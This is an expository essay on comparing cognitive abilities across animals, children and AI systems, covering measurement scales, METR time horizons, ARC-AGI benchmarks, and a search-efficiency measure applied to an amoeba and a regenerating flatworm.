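*Explicitness* is how flexibly the animal can use what it knows. It might reach the same goal by a new method when conditions change, use a familiar method for a new goal, or solve an unfamiliar problem without much trial and error. The piping plover, a small shorebird, has good integration but poor explicitness, because it uses a lot of information to decide whether another animal is a predator but then always responds by pretending to have a broken wing.

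For New Caledonian crows, the evidence that Starzak and Gray cite looks like this.

| Dimension | New Caledonian crows |
|---|---|
| Sources | They learn well from their own actions, and can infer an object's weight from how it moves in a breeze. They show no ability to imitate other crows. |
| Integration | Largely open. An experimenter could test whether a crow acts on facts it has learned only by watching. |
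| Explicitness | Some evidence of flexibility, since they can use one tool to get another. |

A killjoy could accept all of this, and the entry for integration shows which experiment to do next. Explicitness needs particular care because apparent insight can have a simpler cause. For example, some birds pull up food on a string without training, but fail when the string is coiled on a flat surface and pulling doesn't immediately bring the food closer.

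The model is less developed as a measurement. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, but Starzak and Gray assign no numbers to any species, because nobody has a rule for converting behaviour into a score. They suggest averaging the parts of each dimension, which would hide opposite strengths, as a total test score does. A crow that scored 0.9 for learning from its own actions, 0 for learning from others and 0.6 for learning from natural events would average 0.5 for sources, as would an animal that scored 0.5 on all three. Until there is evidence that the parts are correlated, it is safer to report each one separately.

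The model allows for a sharp divide, which would appear as an empty region between humans and all other animals if human causal cognition is far beyond theirs. Starzak and Gray do not assume that people score 1 on everything, and they warn that a gap might exist only because the species that once filled it are extinct.

### Testing whether two kinds are distinct

Hernández-Orallo's main rule is to treat two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This is a useful first check but a lenient one, because we can imagine such a system for almost any two abilities. An actual system that is high on one and low on the other is better evidence, and two systems with opposite strengths are better still.

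To see why, suppose that two tests measure a single ability, and that having more of it never lowers a score on either. If system A beats system B on one test, it can't do worse than B on the other, apart from luck. So if A scores 80 and 40 while B scores 50 and 70, the tests can't be measuring a single ability. If A scores 80 and 70 while B scores 80 and 40, they still could be, because the first test might be too easy to separate the two systems.

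*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) provides an unusually large set of scores to apply this to. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks were about learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone is looking at or trying to do. The table gives the proportion of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

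| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Following a hidden reward as it changes place | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
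| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children of this age deal with the physical world about as well as chimpanzees do, and with the social world much better. If children were just more intelligent in general, they should have led by the same amount in both. The scores only support comparisons between species on the same tasks. A child's score of 0.74 on social tasks can't usefully be compared with its 0.68 on physical ones, because guessing succeeds a third or half of the time on some tasks and never on others.

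The two overall scores don't quite rule out a single ability, since the children might have an advantage that the physical tasks don't measure. But on the individual tasks, chimpanzees beat children at following a hidden reward and using the stick, while children beat chimpanzees at copying a solution, so more than one ability must be involved. Children also beat chimpanzees at finding a reward by its noise, which is a physical task, so the results don't prove that physical and social are the right two kinds.

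Dogs provide better evidence for that division. Herrmann and colleagues cite other experiments in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, a reversal that a single ability can't produce. They also mention another way to divide the children's strengths. The children did well both on social tasks and at judging hidden causes, so their advantage may be in understanding things they can't see, including other people's intentions.

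Even when two abilities are distinct, nobody can measure them separately unless some tasks demand a lot of one and little of the other. If every planning question in a test is also long and full of difficult vocabulary, a system that fails could be bad at planning, at reading or at both.

### How fine the list should be

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, ran into this problem with a list of 18 abilities. They followed the method of ADeLe, which rates what tasks demand on 18 scales of its own, and had two language models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 benchmark questions required. The models hardly agreed on two abilities, one combining attention with inhibitory control and the other being prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Prunty and colleagues dropped both.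 Many of the remaining 16 tended to occur together, with hard questions demanding several at once, so Prunty and colleagues merged those with similar patterns and ended with eight.

They stress that conceptually distinct abilities can still occur together in a set of questions. The eight abilities therefore depend partly on the benchmarks, and someone who wrote questions that were hard in only one respect might separate abilities that occur together in these.

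Longer lists also make each score less precise when the number of test questions is fixed. Suppose a system answers 60% of 400 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. If the questions are divided equally among 16 abilities, each ability has only 25, and the standard error for a score of 60% rises to 9.8 points. A ten-point difference between two systems on one ability could then easily be due to chance.

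But a list that is too short hides important differences. On Herrmann and colleagues' scale for causality, children averaged 0.65 and chimpanzees 0.66, but the children did better on three of the four tasks and much worse on the one that involved using a stick. The average would badly mislead someone interested in tool use. Still, this result isn't enough to show that tool use is a separate ability, since each child and ape had only one attempt at one task, and the children may have had trouble with that particular stick or reward. Other tasks with other tools would show whether the difference is general.

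Splitting an ability makes sense when its parts lead to different predictions about something the reader needs to know and there are enough suitable tasks to measure each part. A short list with subdivisions, like DeepMind's, lets readers choose how much detail to read.

### Are all such lists centred on humans?

Critics often accuse researchers of taking human abilities as the model for all others. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review that covers 40 years of literature and makes this criticism of comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. The criticism also largely applies to the lists above.

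The lists' human focus is most obvious in what they omit. The 14 abilities include sight and hearing but not smell, which makes them a poor basis for describing a dog. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some machines can already perceive with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that their framework does not yet include abilities that people lack. Neither list includes restoring a body plan after an injury, which is what flatworm tissue does best. These gaps may not matter much for deciding whether a machine can do a person's job, but they matter a great deal for a general comparison of minds, where the list has to stay open to new entries.

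The choice of tasks can also make a broad label misleading. Herrmann and colleagues chose their social tasks to test skills that children need to take part in human culture, and human experimenters gave all the tests. They report that, in earlier studies with the same tasks, it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape. Even so, the chimpanzees' score of 0.36 measures social skills of the kind that human culture requires, and it is much weaker evidence of how well they manage rivals and allies in their own groups.

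A subtler problem is that the abilities a task demands can depend on who is doing it. Prunty and colleagues give the example of computer programming, in which people rely heavily on planning and practised skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A high planning rating for a programming task may therefore be accurate only for human programmers. One way to check is to test systems with poor planning scores on the task. If they consistently succeed, the task itself does not demand planning.

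## Choosing a unit for how much ability

To put numbers on a profile like Starzak and Gray's for the crow, researchers need a unit, and the unit they choose determines which comparisons between systems make sense.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

Suppose three dogs watch an experimenter put food under one of several cups, then have to wait before choosing. Dog A can wait up to 10 seconds and still pick the right cup, B can wait up to 20, and C up to 40. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Three of his types can express more and less of an ability.

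| Scale | Changes that do no harm | What one can then say about memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Any that keep the order, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 5, 100 | C has more than B |
| Equal-interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit | C has as much more than B as B has than A |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number, as in going from minutes to seconds | C has twice as much as B |

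Seconds form a ratio scale, so C can wait twice as long as B, but it may not have twice as much memory. Measured in seconds, C's lead over B is double B's lead over A. But if each doubling of the wait takes the same extra amount of memory, the two leads in memory are equal. The order is the same either way, so the waiting times alone give only a ranking of memory.

The choice of unit also affects averages. If one kennel has two dogs that can wait 10 and 40 seconds, and another has two that can each wait 22 seconds, the first kennel has the higher average in seconds, 25 to 22. If we count in doublings, the first kennel's average corresponds to a wait of 20 seconds, so the second kennel's is higher.

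AI researchers have the same trouble with benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, an older test, but it's difficult to say how much harder.

### Michell's objection

Stevens defined measurement as assigning numbers to things according to a rule, which is an easy standard to meet. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997) that this definition had let psychologists skip the step of finding out whether an attribute comes in amounts before working out how to measure it. Length does, because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths, but we can't combine two dogs' memories this way to check whether memory does too.

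There is an indirect test, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964 and which Michell wanted psychologists to use. It needs only the order of the results. Suppose three other dogs choose the right cup this often after each wait:

| | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog D | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Dog E | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Dog F | 60% | 45% | 30% |

The ranking is perfect. D beats E and E beats F at every wait, and every dog does worse the longer it waits. Now suppose that success depends on the dog's amount of memory minus the difficulty of the wait. D does better at 20 seconds than E does at 10, so D's lead over E must outweigh the added difficulty of going from 10 to 20. E does better at 40 seconds than F does at 20, so E's lead over F must outweigh going from 20 to 40. D's lead over F should therefore outweigh going all the way from 10 to 40. But D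 at 40 seconds does worse than F at 10. No amounts of memory and difficulty, combined in this way, can produce these results, although the dogs have a clear order. (With 100 trials behind each figure, the standard error of that last difference would be about 7 points, so a real test would need many more.)

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004) that psychologists do test the assumption that ability is quantitative, whenever they check whether a statistical model that includes it fits people's answers. Such a check tests several assumptions at once, but so do most tests in science. The reply only partly succeeds, because stretching the ability scale and changing the model's curve to match gives exactly the same fit. A good fit therefore can't show which spacing between ability levels is right.

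Another reply is that physicists used and improved thermometers long before they had a settled theory of temperature, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), so it seems unreasonable to forbid psychologists to use numbers until they have proved that abilities are quantities. But the physicists also tested the spacing of their scales. For example, they mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water and checked whether the thermometer showed a temperature halfway between. The history therefore supports both the use of provisional numbers and Michell's demand for tests.

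Michell's objection is strong against the claim that one system has twice the memory or intelligence of another, but it doesn't affect a ranking or a statement such as "C can wait 40 seconds". Researchers who compare AI systems with people have mostly chosen units they can count, such as people, minutes or moves in a game, so the dispute is over how well the count tracks the ability.

### Standing relative to people

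A percentile is the share of a reference group that scores lower than the system being tested. Google DeepMind's framework uses percentiles to report what share of adults a system outperforms at each faculty. Percentiles can be calculated without a theory of the ability, and most readers understand them immediately.

Percentiles only rank people, so equal steps in percentile can correspond to very different gaps in score. If scores follow a bell curve, the 50th and 60th percentiles are 0.25 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) apart, while the 89th and 99th are 1.10 apart. IQ scores look more evenly spaced because testers convert people's ranks to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Because the conversion produces this even spacing, it isn't evidence that intelligence itself has equal steps.

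The result also depends on who is in the group. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test of legal reasoning. That is the 84th percentile among adults in general (mean 60, standard deviation 10) but the 16th among lawyers (mean 75, standard deviation 5). Ranking AI systems against one another is worse, because the group changes every few months. The ADeLe Team makes this objection to scales that depend on the population of models tested, and instead rates tasks by demand level (how much of an ability each one requires).

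Percentiles also run out. Once a chess program beats everyone, every later version is at the top too, however much it improves.

The most serious problem with percentiles arises when the system is unlike the people it is ranked against. A person's percentile on one test helps predict their performance on other tasks because people who do well on one task tend to do well on others. Someone who beats 90% of candidates in a medical exam has probably studied for years and can probably explain a diagnosis to a colleague. A machine might get the same score by recalling similar questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that IQ tests and licensing exams often rely on assumptions that hold for people but not for AI systems.

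The same is true of animals. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, only 23% of the two-and-a-half-year-olds got a reward with a stick, so a chimpanzee that succeeded did better than 77% of them on that task. This doesn't mean the chimpanzee has the mind of a three-year-old, since it would probably fail to copy a solution that most of those children copied easily.

### Human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the system itself works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

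METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

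The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* the human time for a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For a system with a two-hour horizon and *b* = 0.6, the predicted chance is about 86% on a 15-minute task and 14% on a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only about 24 minutes.

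METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, about five doublings from 50 minutes, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

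The tasks changed in between, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. METR (2026) acknowledged this when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the enlarged set.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length could change the trend, and the reanalysis couldn't rule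 one out. For example, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks.

METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each system's results, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent. METR (2026) notes that a system that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The improvement flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success on short tasks even if the system does them as well as before.

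### Why time is not difficulty

A task can take a long time without being hard. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person weeks, but anyone who can copy one page can copy them all. METR excludes such cases by requiring that a task not split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A short task can also be hard, because its length doesn't include the training needed to do it. A radiologist may need ten years of training to be able to spot a tumour in ten seconds.

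METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain why it always succeeded at some of these tasks and always failed at others.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 systems instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Minutes are a ratio scale, so a 30-minute horizon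 is ten times a 3-minute one, but equal multiples don't represent equal gains in ability.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them to be useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons at 80% success estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A time horizon should therefore come with the kind of task and the success rate, as in "27 hours, at 50%, on software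 tasks with checkable answers".

### Learning speed

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can give a system almost any skill by building in the solution or supplying enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skill, given what the system knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. In simplified form:

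intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far a task goes beyond what the system has prepared for. A system scores highly if it starts with little relevant knowledge, gets little practice and still handles unfamiliar cases.

Both terms in the denominator, prior knowledge and experience, matter. Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game. One starts with 90 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of experience, while the other starts with 10 and needs 90. The formula rates them as equally efficient, but someone who counted only experience would call the first nine times as fast. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats readily learned to avoid a taste that came before illness, but not a light and noise that came before it. When electric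 shocks replaced the illness, rats learned to avoid the light and noise but not the taste. How fast a rat learns depends heavily on which connections evolution has prepared it to make.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general procedure can find those. Researchers also have to decide whether to count what a system learned before it started the task. A language model may learn a new game in fewer moves than a child, after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The model is more efficient if researchers count only the moves, but the child may be far more efficient if they count the training as prior knowledge, which belongs in the formula's denominator.

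### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to control for both prior knowledge and experience. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "keep only what is inside the largest rectangle", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely on notions nearly all people have, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them.

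This only partly equalises prior knowledge. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing, which Mitchell says cost close to $5,000 per task. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. After these results, ARC Prize required every result to include its cost.

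The next version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people with no prior training tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. So "humans can solve 100%" describes the group, not a typical person. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, scored 91.25%.

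Cost per task is a convenient measure of efficiency, but it doesn't measure learning speed. If computing prices halve, every system becomes twice as cheap to run without learning any faster. Cost can also favour weak systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program without neural networks that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 per task. The program earned thousands of times as many points per dollar as the 2025 winner, but it is no use to someone who needs most of the puzzles solved.

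ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition. It consists of simple games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. The results since then depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game:

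| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other kind of harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a large effect of this sort with GPT-5.6. As with GPT-4.5's persona, which score to use depends on the purpose, and the standard harness suits comparisons between models.

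ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs for the whole test set, not per task. The 62.7% score cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% score about $19,000. With the standard harness, setting the model to reason less lowered its score and raised the cost, to 38.6% and $48,000 on the medium setting, because it took more actions to finish a game.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind efficiently, if efficiency means using few actions. But counting actions leaves out any possibilities the model tries in its reasoning before it acts and everything it learned in training. Scores near 100% also leave little room to measure further progress, and ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027.

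### The three units compared

Percentiles, time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 scores all compare a system with people, though learning speed in general can be measured without that comparison. Search efficiency compares a system's search with a blind search instead.

| Unit | What it assumes | Where it stops working | Systems it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile among people | The reference group suits the purpose, and the test measures the same ability in the system as in people | Above the best person tested or below the worst; when the group changes | Any system that can take the same test as people |
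| Human time | Tasks that take skilled people longer are harder for the system, and the human times are accurate | Beyond the longest tasks available; on work that is hard to score; where difficulty has little to do with length | Mainly AI systems that do self-contained work on a computer |
| Learning speed | Researchers can count experience and either measure prior knowledge or make it equal | When training has covered similar tasks; on ARC-AGI-3, once a system matches the human baseline on every level | Animals, people and machines that learn, though each needs tasks it can perceive and act on |

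## Measuring search against chance: an amoeba and a flatworm

Percentiles and time horizons are little use for describing a cell that crawls towards a chemical, since no person does anything comparable. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed a measure called search efficiency, or K, which compares such a system with a blind search instead. K is how many factors of ten more efficient the system is than the blind search.

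### The five parts of a problem space

The method builds on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1970s described problem solving, in people and in computer programs, as a search through possible states. Since the possibilities multiply with every step, they thought the job of intelligence was to avoid searching most of them. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a *problem space* by five things: the states a system can be in, including the start and the goal; the operators, or moves between states, each of which uses some resources; the constraints that rule out certain moves; an evaluation of how good each state is for the system; and a horizon, the number of steps ahead the system takes into account.

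In chess, for example, the states are positions on the board and the operators are moves. The constraints include the rule against leaving your king in check, the evaluation might be a count of the pieces, and the horizon is how far ahead the player looks. Newell and Simon treated the last three mainly as part of a player's strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin included them in the definition because living things often change them. They fill in the five parts for two organisms roughly as follows.

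| Part | An amoeba following a chemical | A flatworm regrowing its head |
|---|---|---|
| States | About 500 patches of the cell's surface | Densities of cell types and voltages along the body |
| Operators | Pushing out a bulge, or pseudopod, about every 15 seconds | Cells dividing, moving and specialising |
| Constraints | Tension that stops a bulge before it tears the cell | Chemical and electrical signals that fix which end is the head |
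| Evaluation | Energy used per unit of distance | How far the worm's shape is from normal |
| Horizon | 1 step of 0.3 seconds | About 22,000 steps of 1 second |

The two calculations of K use very little of this. For the amoeba, Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K from distances across a dish, not patches of the cell's surface, and for the flatworm they use combinations of genes, not cell densities and voltages. The horizons don't enter either calculation, and they are weak evidence of foresight. The flatworm's horizon of about six hours is just the length of one phase in the division of its stem cells, and a process can take six hours without anticipating anything six hours away.

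### The formula

K = log₁₀(blind cost / system's own cost)

The blind cost is the average cost of reaching the goal by choosing at random among the allowed moves. The blind searcher must have the same moves, constraints and costs as the real system, since any extra handicap would inflate K. Cost can be measured in energy, but both worked examples use time.

A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance. At a K of 1, it reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources a blind search would use, and at 2, with a hundredth. Halving the resources the system uses adds about 0.3 to K. K can also be negative, and a system with a K of −1 uses ten times as many resources as a blind search.

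Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that K adds up across stages when the overall saving is the product of the savings at each stage. Suppose a blind search for food takes 10,000 units of effort, a sense of smell cuts this to 100, and a memory of past meals cuts it further to 10. Smell contributes a K of 2 and memory a K of 1, for a total of 3. But the K values of two separate tasks done one after the other don't add. If each task takes 1,000 units blind and 10 for the system, each has a K of 2, and so do both together, because 2,000 divided by 20 is still 100.

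### The amoeba

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba about 10 micrometres across. When starving, it crawls towards higher levels of a chemical called cyclic AMP, and it can detect a concentration difference of a few percent between one side of its body and the other. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that follows this chemical to a patch of nutrients 100 micrometres away.

For the blind cost they use a measure of how fast unguided cells spread out as they wander, which they put at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this figure gives the time:

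100² / 40 = 250 minutes = 15,000 seconds

100² / 30 = 333 minutes = 20,000 seconds

They take the cell's own time to be 100 seconds. The cell is therefore 150 to 200 times as fast as a blind search, and K is about 2.2 to 2.3. A common variant of the formula divides by twice the motility, which would lower K by 0.3.

The figure of 100 seconds looks too short, because a cell would have to crawl at 60 micrometres a minute to cover 100 micrometres in that time. *The physics of eukaryotic chemotaxis* (Levine and Rappel, 2013), one of the two sources that Chis-Ciure and Levin cite for the figure, gives a speed of about 10 micrometres a minute. At that speed the trip takes 600 seconds, and K falls to between 1.4 and 1.5. Cells also don't crawl in straight lines. According to Levine and Rappel, a cell's progress up the gradient is typically at most about 0.7 of the distance it travels. At a ratio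 of 0.7, the trip takes about 860 seconds and K falls to between 1.2 and 1.4.

The blind time is even less certain. Chis-Ciure and Levin took their range for motility from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021), which reports 40.2 square micrometres a minute in air with 0.4% oxygen and 19.2 in ordinary air. The lower figure raises K, because a cell that wanders less takes longer to find anything by chance. An amoeba in ordinary air would therefore get a higher K than one short of oxygen, even if both crawled to the food equally fast.

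An amoeba's movement also isn't entirely random when it has no signal to follow. Li, Nørrelykke and Cox (2008), in *Persistent Cell Motion in the Absence of External Signals*, tracked isolated cells for about ten hours with no food or signal nearby. The cells kept roughly the same direction for about nine minutes at a time and tended to follow a left turn with a right one, which kept them from circling. In simulations with scattered targets, cells moving this way found 1.6 to 2.4 times as many targets per hour as a random walk, a K of 0.2 to 0.4 before the cell has sensed anything. Their measured speed and persistence imply a motility of about 128, several times the figure Chis-Ciure and Levin use. *A Quorum-Sensing Factor in Vegetative Dictyostelium Discoideum Cells* reports that starved cells hold a direction for longer than feeding ones, so the baseline also depends on when the cell last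 ate.

The largest problem is that the formula for blind time ignores where the food is. It gives roughly the time a wandering cell needs to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction, but the nutrients are in only one direction. On an unlimited surface, the average time for a random walk to find a particular small patch is infinite. In a dish, it depends on the dish's size. If a patch with a radius of 10 micrometres lies in the middle of a round dish 2 millimetres across, a cell that starts 100 micrometres from the centre, with a motility of 35, would need about 23 days on average to find it blind.

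| Assumptions | Blind time (seconds) | Own time (seconds) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chis-Ciure and Levin's figures | 15,000–20,000 | 100 | 2.2–2.3 |
| Crawling straight at 10 micrometres a minute | 15,000–20,000 | 600 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Same speed, with 0.7 of the path up the gradient | 15,000–20,000 | 860 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Straight path, motility in ordinary air | 31,000 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Straight path, motility implied by Li and colleagues | 4,700 | 600 | 0.9 |
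| Straight path, small patch in a 2-millimetre dish | 2 million | 600 | 3.5 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin call K robust here because raising the motility from 30 to 40 changes it by less than 0.13. That figure is correct, but this change in motility covers only a small part of the uncertainty. All the values in the table are above zero, so an amoeba that follows a gradient beats chance, but the size of its advantage is uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

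### The flatworm

The second example is *Dugesia japonica*, a planarian. Barium chloride destroys its head within three days in about 83% of worms. If the worms stay in the solution, new tissue appears after about 15 days, and by day 37 they have a new head that tolerates barium. If the worms then spend 30 days in fresh water, barium destroys the head again within 24 hours, so the tolerance isn't a permanent genetic change.

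*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* asks how the cells know which genes to turn up or down, since flatworms are unlikely to have met barium often enough to evolve a response to it. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat this as a search. About 2,700 genes differed in activity in the adapted heads, and they assume that survival depends on changing the right ten. The number of ways to choose ten genes from 2,700 is about 5.6 × 10²⁷. A worm without its head has about 100,000 stem cells, each of which divides about every 30 hours. If every cell tries one combination per division, working through them all takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds:

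K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

The figure of ten genes is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With five genes there are 1.2 × 10¹⁵ combinations and K is about 8.6. With two there are 3.6 million, which the cells could try in about 45 days, so K is about 0.1 and the worm barely beats chance. If a single gene were enough, the cells could try all 2,700 genes in the first 30 hours, and the worm would have done about 30 times worse than a blind search.

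K also depends on which genes the blind searcher can choose from. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, partly because they limited the choice to genes that the worm actually changed. Choosing ten from all 138,026 known coding sequences would raise K to about 38. But *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* reports differences between barium-exposed worms and controls in only 132 of 39,721 genes. Choosing ten from those 132 gives a K of about 8.

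| Genes that matter | Pool | Combinations | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138,026 | 7 × 10⁴⁴ | 38 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 132 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |

All of these figures assume that exactly one combination works, which is not a conservative assumption. Bodies often have several ways to make up for a blocked channel. If one combination in a billion works, the blind search needs about a billion tries however many combinations there are, and K drops from 21 to 2.5. If one in a million works, K is about −0.5. Nobody has measured the fraction that works, so the claim that 21 is a minimum is hard to accept. There are also errors in the opposite direction. If each of the ten genes has to go specifically up or down, the blind searcher has 1,024 times as many possibilities, which adds 3 to K.

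### What partial success is worth

The calculation also assumes that nine correct genes are no better than none. *On Drift Induced by Local Transition Asymmetry in Combinatorial State Spaces* (Ishizaki, 2026) analyses a random walk that searches for a particular set of items by swapping one item at a time. Applied to ten genes from 2,700, the analysis shows how little a blind search gains by getting close. With nine of the ten genes right, there are 26,900 possible swaps, of which 24,201 replace a correct gene with a wrong one and only one completes the set.

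A search is much easier when the searcher can tell that it is getting closer. Take a lock with ten dials of ten digits each. Opening it by random guessing takes ten billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open it in at most 100. A burglar who knows only to turn each dial until it clicks therefore has a K of 8, mostly because the lock signals each correct digit.

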